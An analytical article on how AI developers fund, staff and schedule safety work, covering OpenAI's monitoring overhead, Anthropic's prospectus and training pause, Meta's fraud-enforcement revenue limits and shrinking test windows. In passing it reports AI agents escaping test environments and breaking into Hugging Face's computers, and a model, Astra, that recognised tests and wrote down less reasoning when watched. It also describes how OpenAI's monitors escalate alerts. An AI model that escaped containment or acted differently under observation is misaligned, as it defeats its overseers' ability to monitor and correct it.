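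According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Most people would have understood the pledge to mean far more, though the figure would fit the reading in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it has not broken the literal promise. The team, however, lasted less than a year and never learned when the rest of the compute was coming.

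The age of the hardware makes the figure harder to interpret. If 2 per cent of a company's chips were old ones that ran at a third of the speed of the rest, they would do only about 0.7 per cent of its computing. Old chips may also have too little memory to run the newest models efficiently, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to study.

### Monitoring after the Hugging Face incident

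OpenAI's figures for 2026 mostly concern monitoring, a different kind of safety work from Superalignment's research. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Months earlier, employees had warned executives, including Brockman, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. The New York Times reported the warnings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Chen's interview with MIT Technology Review. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company recognised that it needed to move faster, had slowed development and was now monitoring models in real time.

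Monitoring of this kind uses a lot of computing power because some AI systems have to check the work of others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning they can see. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

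In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for some of its riskiest work. The requirement covered evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, whenever the model could use tools and was at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI then extended it to all tool use by Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computing needed to run a model and produce its output, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of it because the model has to make many attempts. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure is not 20 per cent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, although the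 article's headline refers to companies devoting 20 per cent of their resources to alignment problems.

The share of all computing that goes to monitoring is

monitoring's share = 0.20 × m

where m is the share of all computing that goes to the inference being monitored. If m is 10 per cent, monitoring takes 2 per cent of the company's computing. If m is 50 per cent, it takes 10 per cent. Even if the company did nothing except run models and monitor them, the share could not exceed about 17 per cent, because 20 units of monitoring would accompany every 100 units of inference.

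OpenAI said that it would not bill customers for the overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The company therefore bears the cost itself, though the money could come from a product's budget or a central one. Unless OpenAI found a cheaper way to monitor, the cost has probably grown as monitoring expanded. By November, the company was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

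According to *Media Monitor*, Chen said in the September interview that OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. This is consistent with the August estimate. If the whole shift went to monitoring, and monitoring used 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it covered, that inference would make up between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's computing.

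However, Chen's figure is only the increase in safety work's share of compute. If that share was 2 per cent before, it would now be 7 to 12 per cent, and if it was 10 per cent, it would now be 15 to 20 per cent. The extra compute does seem to have helped. On 20 September, agents again reached computers that they were not meant to access. OpenAI's systems did not stop the agents from getting out, but the company said that the systems flagged the activity within 15 minutes.

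The shift could also be much larger than the 2023 pledge. In the example of the company that doubles its capacity every year, 5 to 10 per cent of the fourth year's computing is 40 to 80 units, two to four times the whole pledge on its narrowest readings. If OpenAI's capacity has grown at a similar rate, it could satisfy the version of the pledge it gave the senators mostly by monitoring its own agents, without giving anyone the chips for the research that Superalignment had hoped to do.

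Restricting a potentially dangerous model doesn't automatically give safety researchers more chips. On 7 August, OpenAI found evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that models of Astra's class had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in this work, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

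OpenAI says that compute remains valuable when new controls arrive, so researchers find other uses for it. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work some priority by moving it into the secure environments first. But a safety team that wants the chips freed by a restriction still has to ask for them and compete with every other team whose experiments are ready to run.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

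No comparable figure for Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to be public. Anthropic's safety share would be useful to know, because one percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million. Even if both companies published percentages, comparing them with OpenAI's would tell readers little unless each company explained what it had counted.

Some work is hard to classify. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the chips in its reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models for runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A company could count those runs as safety work or as part of model development. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That description could cover a large part of post-training.

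Safety's share of computing power also depends on which total is used. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computing power in a quarter, 400 for research and training and the rest for serving customers. If all its safety work falls within the 400, safety's share of research and training is 2.5 times its share of the company's total.

| What the company counts as safety (invented figures) | Units | Share of research and training | Share of all computing |
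|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 8 | 2% | 0.8% |
| Also dangerous-capability tests | 20 | 5% | 2% |
| Also monitoring of training runs | 60 | 15% | 6% |
| Also post-training for refusals and honesty | 80 | 20% | 8% |

This company could truthfully report that safety receives either 0.8 per cent or 20 per cent of its computing power, without changing how it allocates its chips. It could raise the figure further by counting idle chips reserved for safety teams. If it counted chips rather than the work they do, it could also meet a target by giving safety teams hardware that other teams don't want.

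A change in safety's share can mislead too. If the share drops from 5 to 3 per cent while the company's total computing power doubles, safety teams have a fifth more than before. That may be plenty for a team running a fixed set of experiments, but it would not be enough for monitoring, which has to grow roughly in proportion to the activity it covers. Alignment researchers who need to experiment on the company's largest models are somewhere in between, because the same experiment tends to need more computing power with each new generation of models.

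## Who controls money and staff

A safety team with plenty of chips still needs people to design experiments and interpret the results. Most large companies decide how many people each team may have in an annual plan, which the finance chief bases on a revenue forecast. Suppose Tern, the small company that sells an assistant to hospitals, expects its revenue to rise from $100 million to $150 million next year. The finance chief works out how much Tern can spend, and the chief executive then gives each department a budget and a hiring quota, the number of people it may employ.

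If revenue grows by half and every team may grow by 10 per cent, a safety team of 20 people grows to 22 but has 27 per cent fewer people per dollar of revenue. As with computing power, the shortage is worst for the staff who investigate misuse.

Mid-year cuts can hurt a safety team more than other teams even when they look fair. Suppose sales and safety each get ten new posts in January. Sales fills one a week, while safety, which needs rarer skills, fills one a month. If the finance chief freezes hiring at the end of June, sales has filled all ten posts and safety loses four.

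The revenue target affects the safety team less directly. If reaching the $150 million depends on launching a new version in March, the company plans for that date before anyone asks the safety lead how long testing will take. The safety lead can request more testers, but delaying the launch until May would mean missing the target. The head of sales can write on the form that five more people will bring in $4 million, while the safety lead can only guess how much five more people would reduce the chance of a failure.

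### When only one executive sees the figures

The executive who puts the plan together sees the forecast, the cash, the chip orders and every department's unfilled posts. A safety lead who sees only a request form has none of this information. If the finance chief says there is no money for two more testers, the safety lead can't tell whether the company is short of money or would rather spend it on something else. The safety lead also can't point out that marketing has had six posts empty since spring.

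Whoever controls the figures can also change how long a company tests a model. In the earlier invented example, each week of testing cost $20 million in lost revenue, and the best testing time was 6.7 weeks. If the product manager puts the loss at $40 million a week and nobody can check it, even a chief executive who cares about all the harm will stop testing after ln(150/40) / 0.3, or 4.4, weeks. A chief executive who had the right figure but ignored half the harm would stop at the same time. The product manager may believe the higher figure, since it is hard to know how many customers would have bought a few weeks later.

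Giving the safety lead access to the accounts would let someone with a different interest question such estimates. But a listed company has to limit who knows its results before it publishes them, and a safety lead who knows where the spare money is may spend more of the year lobbying for it. The safety lead also knows things that a finance chief can't easily judge, such as whether a test really needs six weeks.

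A finance chief who reports to the chief executive can do some of this checking. At OpenAI, finance chief Sarah Friar instead reported from August 2025 to Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications (Nusca, 2026, *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team*). According to an August 2025 report on the website techyes, Simo would also oversee the operating and product chiefs and the leaders of legal, policy and human resources, though OpenAI had not settled the reporting lines. Under that arrangement, the executive responsible for the consumer products would also have managed the people who checked the forecasts and ran the hiring.

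Under the same plan, Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, would report to Altman, which would have given Heidecke a more direct route to the chief executive than Friar had. Such a route helps in raising an alarm, but is less useful in a budget dispute if another part of the company holds the figures. Friar may not have seen all the figures either. Nusca relays a report by The Information that Altman had excluded Friar from key financial meetings, including one on a subject she had previously helped to discuss.

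This arrangement changed in April 2026, when Simo went on sick leave. Brockman took over products, while Friar, the strategy chief and the revenue chief covered the business side, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. Simo has since left, and it is unclear whether Friar now reports to Altman or to Brockman. If she reports to Brockman, he oversees products, computing and finance. There is no public evidence that Friar's reporting line led OpenAI to refuse a safety team money, so any effect on safety budgets is a guess.

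### Meta's revenue limit

The clearest case of a revenue limit on protective work comes from Meta's handling of advertising fraud, not from AI development. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote "Let's be cautious" and told colleagues that they had "specific revenue guardrails".

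The limit applied to all the advertisements the team blocked, both scams and honest ones blocked by mistake. Because correct decisions used up the allowance too, the team would have to stop sooner as it got better at finding fraud. There is a decent argument for counting the mistakes, since wrongly blocking a shop's advertising does it real harm, and a team whose mistakes count against it will try to make fewer.

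According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, about 26 times the $135 million limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to the same document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Most of the losses fell on the people whom the advertisers cheated, so Meta was in much the same position as the product manager who bears a fifth of the harm.

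Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also denied that the company acted against scams only when regulators forced it to. Other documents give some support to his claim about the limit. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from an estimated 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, or almost 19 times the supposed limit. The limit may have been loose or covered only some of the work, or Meta may have expected honest advertisers to buy most of the space that the scammers left.

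A revenue limit can also affect which remedies a team chooses. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it kept selling advertisements to suspected fraudsters but charged them more in advertising auctions, which recovered some of the revenue lost from selling fewer scam advertisements. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

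AI companies also earn money from customers who break their rules. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). With the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that thezvi reports, that comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have done nothing more dangerous than resell access.

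Anthropic keeps earning revenue from such customers while it investigates them, then restricts or blocks their accounts. It told investors that it expected the share to fall as enforcement improved, and that the effect on growth was uncertain. There is no sign that Anthropic limits how much revenue its enforcement staff may cost it. But if those staff reported to a manager with a sales target, each improvement in their work would make the target harder to meet.

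### What Anthropic told investors about safety costs

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus described by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. It also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

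This is unusually frank for a company whose public image rests on safety. But a prospectus is where a company lists everything that might go wrong, as Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies stock market listings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Of the three resources, money looks the least scarce. According to thezvi's account of the filing, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The Indian Express reports that it has also signed deals for chips and other computing capacity that could cost up to $807 billion within ten years, so not all of the cash is free to spend. Still, a safety lead there who couldn't get approval for another researcher would have reason to doubt that the salary was the obstacle.

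Sales put more pressure on safety work than a lack of cash does. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many can switch to a competitor's model without breaking a contract. A product manager can therefore make a strong case against almost any release delay.

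In the public version of its prospectus, filed in October, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. As an example, it said it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches, a blog highly critical of the company, quotes the warning and objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

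The cost of such a delay is hard to estimate. A month's delay in pretraining need not mean a month's lost sales, since the company can keep selling its existing models and may make up some of the time later. Anthropic announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks, and its shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose about 7 per cent that morning. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

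Thezvi believes Anthropic used the prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, a finance chief could later argue that investors never agreed to large sacrifices. The prospectus's warnings may still help safety staff, because anyone who bought the shares had been told that safety could slow the company down.

According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic also argues that AI has to become more powerful to become safer. The argument has some merit, since researchers can't test a safeguard for a very capable model without having such a model. But it makes safety spending harder to measure, because a research chief could use it to describe almost any large training run as safety work, and a finance chief would struggle to disprove that.

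OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing until 2027. Altman told Fortune about the delay in September 2026 and cited safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Waiting temporarily spares OpenAI's managers the pressure of public quarterly results. Safety may not have been the only reason. In April, Nusca had described Friar as reportedly sceptical of a listing in late 2026, which suggests that doubts about the timetable arose well before the summer's security incidents. A private company still has investors and revenue targets, so the delay doesn't by itself give a safety team more money or staff.

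### Moving staff in a hurry

By the end of November, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It then announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of its workforce, though they must be a larger share of its technical staff.

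The transfers look like a real commitment because Anthropic took people from the teams that build and run the models it sells. They were also quick, because a new employee may take months to recruit and months more to learn the company's systems, whereas an engineer who has worked on reinforcement learning can start improving a model's behaviour almost at once.

Some of the work would also have been hard to budget for, because a finance chief could hardly have known a year earlier how many engineers it would take. Anthropic, for example, said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

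However, Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. The company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training its next model. If meeting that standard took more than 100 extra people, the ordinary budget had not provided enough staff to meet it. The transfers may also have disrupted less of the company's other work, since some pretraining engineers presumably had less to do during the delay.

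So the transfers can show both strong commitment now and an inadequate budget before. What happens to the transferred staff afterwards matters more, as an example from Meta's anti-fraud work illustrates. In 2024, Meta estimated that 19 per cent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to address the problem, and the share fell to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent.

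According to a document quoted by The Pulitzer Prizes, the team was asked to pause after a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone replied that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Even by this account, Meta had assigned a temporary team to a continuing fraud problem. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, so the team's closure may explain only part of the rebound.

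Companies can also move staff and computing power away from protective work. In 2023, Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that managers told safety staff to limit their use of the company's computers and "keep the lights on". Layoffs had removed everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about misuse of their brands. Stone said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

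The effect of Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety teams depends largely on whether their posts move with them. If the engineers are only on loan, their old managers may still decide their pay and promotion, and may want them back before a launch, when safety teams are busiest. If the posts move permanently, the safety teams can plan around them. The teams that lost people might then hire replacements, which would restore capabilities work without taking anything away from safety.

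Anthropic is also trying out a rule that gives safety staff earlier access to new models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety staff may use the model as soon as it is cleared for internal work. Since AI agents now do some of the work of researchers, the rule could give these staff two weeks of better help than colleagues elsewhere in the company get. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody checks how it uses the model during those days.

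### Should safety get a fixed share?

Safety teams would depend less on emergency transfers if they had a guaranteed share of the budget. The best-known proposal comes from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Their paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

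If safety work gets a fixed share of the budget, the safety lead doesn't have to predict the return on each project, and a product manager can't take the money back in a bad quarter. The safety budget also grows automatically when the company spends more on making its models capable. If all the leading companies adopted the same share, none would fall behind the others by doing so.

Anthropic probably spends much less than a third of its research budget on safety. The Indian Express reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, and computing power is only part of a research budget.

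If Anthropic's research total stayed the same, safety research would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third of it. If the company kept its other research at its current size, safety research would have to grow almost eightfold, from 6 units to 47, alongside 94 units of other research. Few research groups could grow that fast and still do good work, because experienced people would spend most of their time recruiting and supervising. A company could phase in the increase over several years, but some of the dangers the proposal's supporters worry about may arrive sooner.

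A target also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety work. The invented company that could truthfully report either 0.8 or 20 per cent of its computing as safety work could report a share much closer to a third by counting more of its post-training. The stricter the target, the more its finance chief would gain from a generous definition. An outside auditor could apply a common definition to every company, but someone would first have to write one that researchers accept.

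The need for safety work also doesn't scale neatly with a research budget. Suppose one developer spends $300 million a year on AI research and another spends $30 billion. If the target were to spend a third of that on safety, the first would spend $100 million and the second $10 billion. Yet a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may cost the two companies similar amounts, while the cost of monitoring customers depends on how many there are. The smaller company might have more money than it can use well, and the larger one might meet its target and still have too few people monitoring its agents.

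Finally, a minimum can turn into a maximum. Once safety has its third, a finance chief can cite that share to refuse further requests, even if researchers have just found something alarming. The proposal's wording, "at least", allows for more, but a safety lead would still have to argue for it in the usual way.

No frontier developer is known to have published its total spending on safety for 2025 or 2026, so it's hard to say how much money a third would add. Anthropic's figures allow only a very rough estimate of its spending on computing for safety research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to research, and the July week was typical, safety research used about $270 million of computing in those six months. If research took only a quarter, the figure would be about $134 million. Neither estimate includes salaries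 or the cost of monitoring customers.

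## How release dates limit safety testing

A safety team with enough chips, money and people can still run out of time, because much of its testing has to wait for a nearly finished model. Pretraining alone can take months, as Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Anthropic and outside safety groups test the model only after post-training. If an earlier stage overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have less time.

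### A twelve-week plan

The larger invented company, which loses $20 million in revenue for each week of delay, has finished pretraining a model and promised customers a launch in twelve weeks. The plan allows seven weeks for post-training, four for safety testing and repairs, and one for preparing the launch, but post-training takes ten weeks.

| Weeks (invented figures) | Original plan | Overrun, launch date kept | Overrun, testing kept |
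|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Testing and repairs | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Launch preparation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **15** |
| Chance of failure at release | 3.0% | 7.4% | 3.0% |

Post-training took 43 per cent longer than planned, and testing lost three quarters of its time. The chances of failure come from the formula in the earlier example, in which a failure costs society $5 billion. Keeping the release date therefore adds about $220 million of expected harm to avoid losing $60 million of revenue. A product manager who bears a fifth of the harm would still keep the date, because waiting would save that manager about $44 million and cost $60 million. The manager can shorten testing by leaving the date unchanged, without proposing any cuts to the tests.

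The table probably understates the damage, because testing happens in rounds. Suppose a round of tests takes a week and a repair takes another. In four weeks the team can test the model, repair it and test it again. In one week it can only test, and if it finds a problem, the company must either launch with it or break a promise to customers. Extra staff and chips let the team run more tests at once, but it still can't test a repair until the engineers have made it.

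Testers can also start before the model is finished. In the example, they could spend the three extra weeks on earlier versions and use the last week to check what had changed. This works well if the late changes are small. But post-training probably overran because something was wrong with the model, in which case the engineers may still have been making large changes near the end.

### From six months to a few days

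The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about six months of testing. A person who had tested it told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

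Automated tests can do overnight what once took people weeks, so a few days of testing in 2025 may have covered as much ground as a month or more in 2022. But automated tests mostly detect what their designers have already thought of. If testers needed two months to notice an ability in GPT-4, testers with five days would probably have missed it unless someone had already written a test for it.

OpenAI has also tested versions other than the one it sold. In its safety report on o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, the dangerous-capability results came from a near-final version. OpenAI said the earlier results still applied because the later changes were incremental, such as improvements in following instructions and formats. That may well be right for o1, but OpenAI was judging its own late changes, and it could have checked that judgement by repeating a sample of the tests on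 the final version.

These cases are old by the standards of the field, and in 2026 no frontier developer appears to publish how many days it spends testing each model. Release dates give a rough idea of the time pressure. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, about seven weeks later on 9 November. A company that launched at this rate and tested each launch for six months would be testing nearly four launches at any moment. Related models can share some results, so the real burden would be smaller. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported.

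Single tests are also getting long. The prospectus disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In five days, a team could run only three 34-hour sessions back to back, so it would have to run many at once to learn how often a model does something dangerous. Checking the set-up also takes time. In these tests, an outside partner had mistakenly left internet access on, despite instructions to turn it off.

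More time doesn't help much if the tests can't show whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the testing of OpenAI's Astra. Testers found that the model could tell it was in a test about half the time, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By this account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Another fortnight of the same tests would have had the same problem. The testers needed better tests, and the research to design them has to start long before the last four weeks of a schedule.

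80,000 Hours also attributes the hurry to competition. Each week a company waits, a rival can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. A developer may sincerely want everyone to slow down but still refuse to do so first.

### Launches that waited

AI developers do sometimes postpone launches. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but Amodei later said only that it would come "at some point". The Decoder linked the delay to the difficulty several companies were having in improving their models, not to safety. If a company can postpone a launch because a model isn't good enough to sell, it can presumably also do so because its testers are worried.

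Days before Anthropic planned to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company's safety staff warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told employees to take the time they needed to evaluate the risk, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article that retells a Bloomberg report. Anthropic delayed the launch by about a week, and the model turned out to be less risky than the staff had feared.

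The staff had a specific question that they could answer in a week, and the answer could have changed the launch. But the delay was short, and the tests did not confirm the staff's fear. Nobody knows how long Amodei would have waited if the tests had confirmed it and the repair had needed two months. As is typical, the warning came late, and the staff had time to investigate it only because the chief executive was willing to move the date.

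Anthropic's delay with Mythos in 2026 was much longer. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That estimate is his own, but four months is a long time to keep a finished product from most customers. The delay is also hard to explain as something done for show, since Amodei mentioned the lost lead only months afterwards.

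Delaying releases for testing may reduce American companies' lead over foreign competitors less than executives fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might stay roughly the same. This is little reassurance to an executive whose main competitor is another American company, which may launch first.

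ChinaTalk also points out that holding back a finished model doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer can keep training the next model and its employees can keep using the unreleased one. Delaying the launch also doesn't reduce the risk of an accident during training or theft of the weights. To reduce those risks, a company has to delay the training itself.

### The training pauses of 2026

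After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the halted work job by job to decide what could resume. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend the monitoring.

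OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August while the company sought more evidence from smaller runs that its training produced well-behaved models. 80,000 Hours later put that pause at a few weeks. OpenAI halted training again in September, and on 28 September it stopped the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

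OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The pause probably cost less than a complete stop would suggest, because researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models. Near-term sales may also have suffered little. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The escape on 20 September showed that the pause had improved monitoring more than containment.

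Anthropic was then arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to an Axios report relayed by The Next Web. Three months later it announced a pause, moving the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to improve security and alignment.

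Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also begun to assess whether a major new training method is safe, and whether staff can monitor the resulting model, before adopting it. It makes sense to do this work before pretraining, because once a run has started on a poorly protected cluster, moving it takes time and the weights are already exposed.

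Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can catch up. Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". He also argued in the essay that six weeks was a lot in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

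Tech Trenches notes that every model the company could sell that quarter had come out before the announcement. The revenue at risk is in 2027, when a competitor might sell a newer model for six weeks before Anthropic releases its own.

### How much the delays slow AI down

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the figure. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, and then start the run with better methods than they would have had in November.

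Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research causes a longer delay in the same forecast, because it applies to each new generation. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

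Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by this estimate a 60-day rule would provide about four months.

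These figures come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment. The delay will have been worth much more than three days if the new clusters stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the next model, and less if the clusters would have been ready in November anyway. The estimate is most useful as evidence against the idea that a short delay by one company gives everyone else time to prepare.

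### Time for testing or only a later date

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that pacing should give a developer enough time to meet a safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. In the twelve-week example, delaying the launch by three weeks helps only if the extra time goes to testing. If the engineers use it to make the assistant better at coding, the company launches in week 15 with one week of testing, having paid $60 million without reducing the risk.

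OpenAI's hold on its largest run comes close to what Toner describes, because the company wanted evidence before it would resume. Anthropic's pretraining delay is also conditional. Amodei said it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory. The 14-day rule, by contrast, ends on a set day whatever the safety staff have found. It can still be useful if they have their experiments ready when the model arrives, since a fortnight is too short to design them from scratch.

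A pretraining delay also provides no testing of the next model, which doesn't exist yet. Suppose Anthropic had privately planned to launch that model in June. If the launch moves to mid-July, testers keep all the time they were due to have. If it stays in June, the six weeks lost to the delay must be cut from later stages of the schedule, and testing is the last of these. A company could therefore delay training for the sake of safety and then test the finished model for less time than planned. Anthropic has not published a launch date for the model, so outsiders can't tell which will happen.

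The November date is just as hard to check. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its chips to post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. A stronger argument against a fake pause is the legal risk of misleading investors in a prospectus, which even Tech Trenches accepts.

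Anthropic's prospectus said the company delayed the training run to protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The legal risk of making false statements in a prospectus makes that reason more credible, but it doesn't support the aim of improving alignment, which comes from Amodei's essay. Anthropic was a listed company by the time of the essay, and shareholders can sue over knowingly false statements, but "the quality of its alignment" is too vague a goal for a court to check. There is therefore good reason to believe that Anthropic postponed the run and that security was a reason, but it is much less certain how much alignment work the delay made possible.

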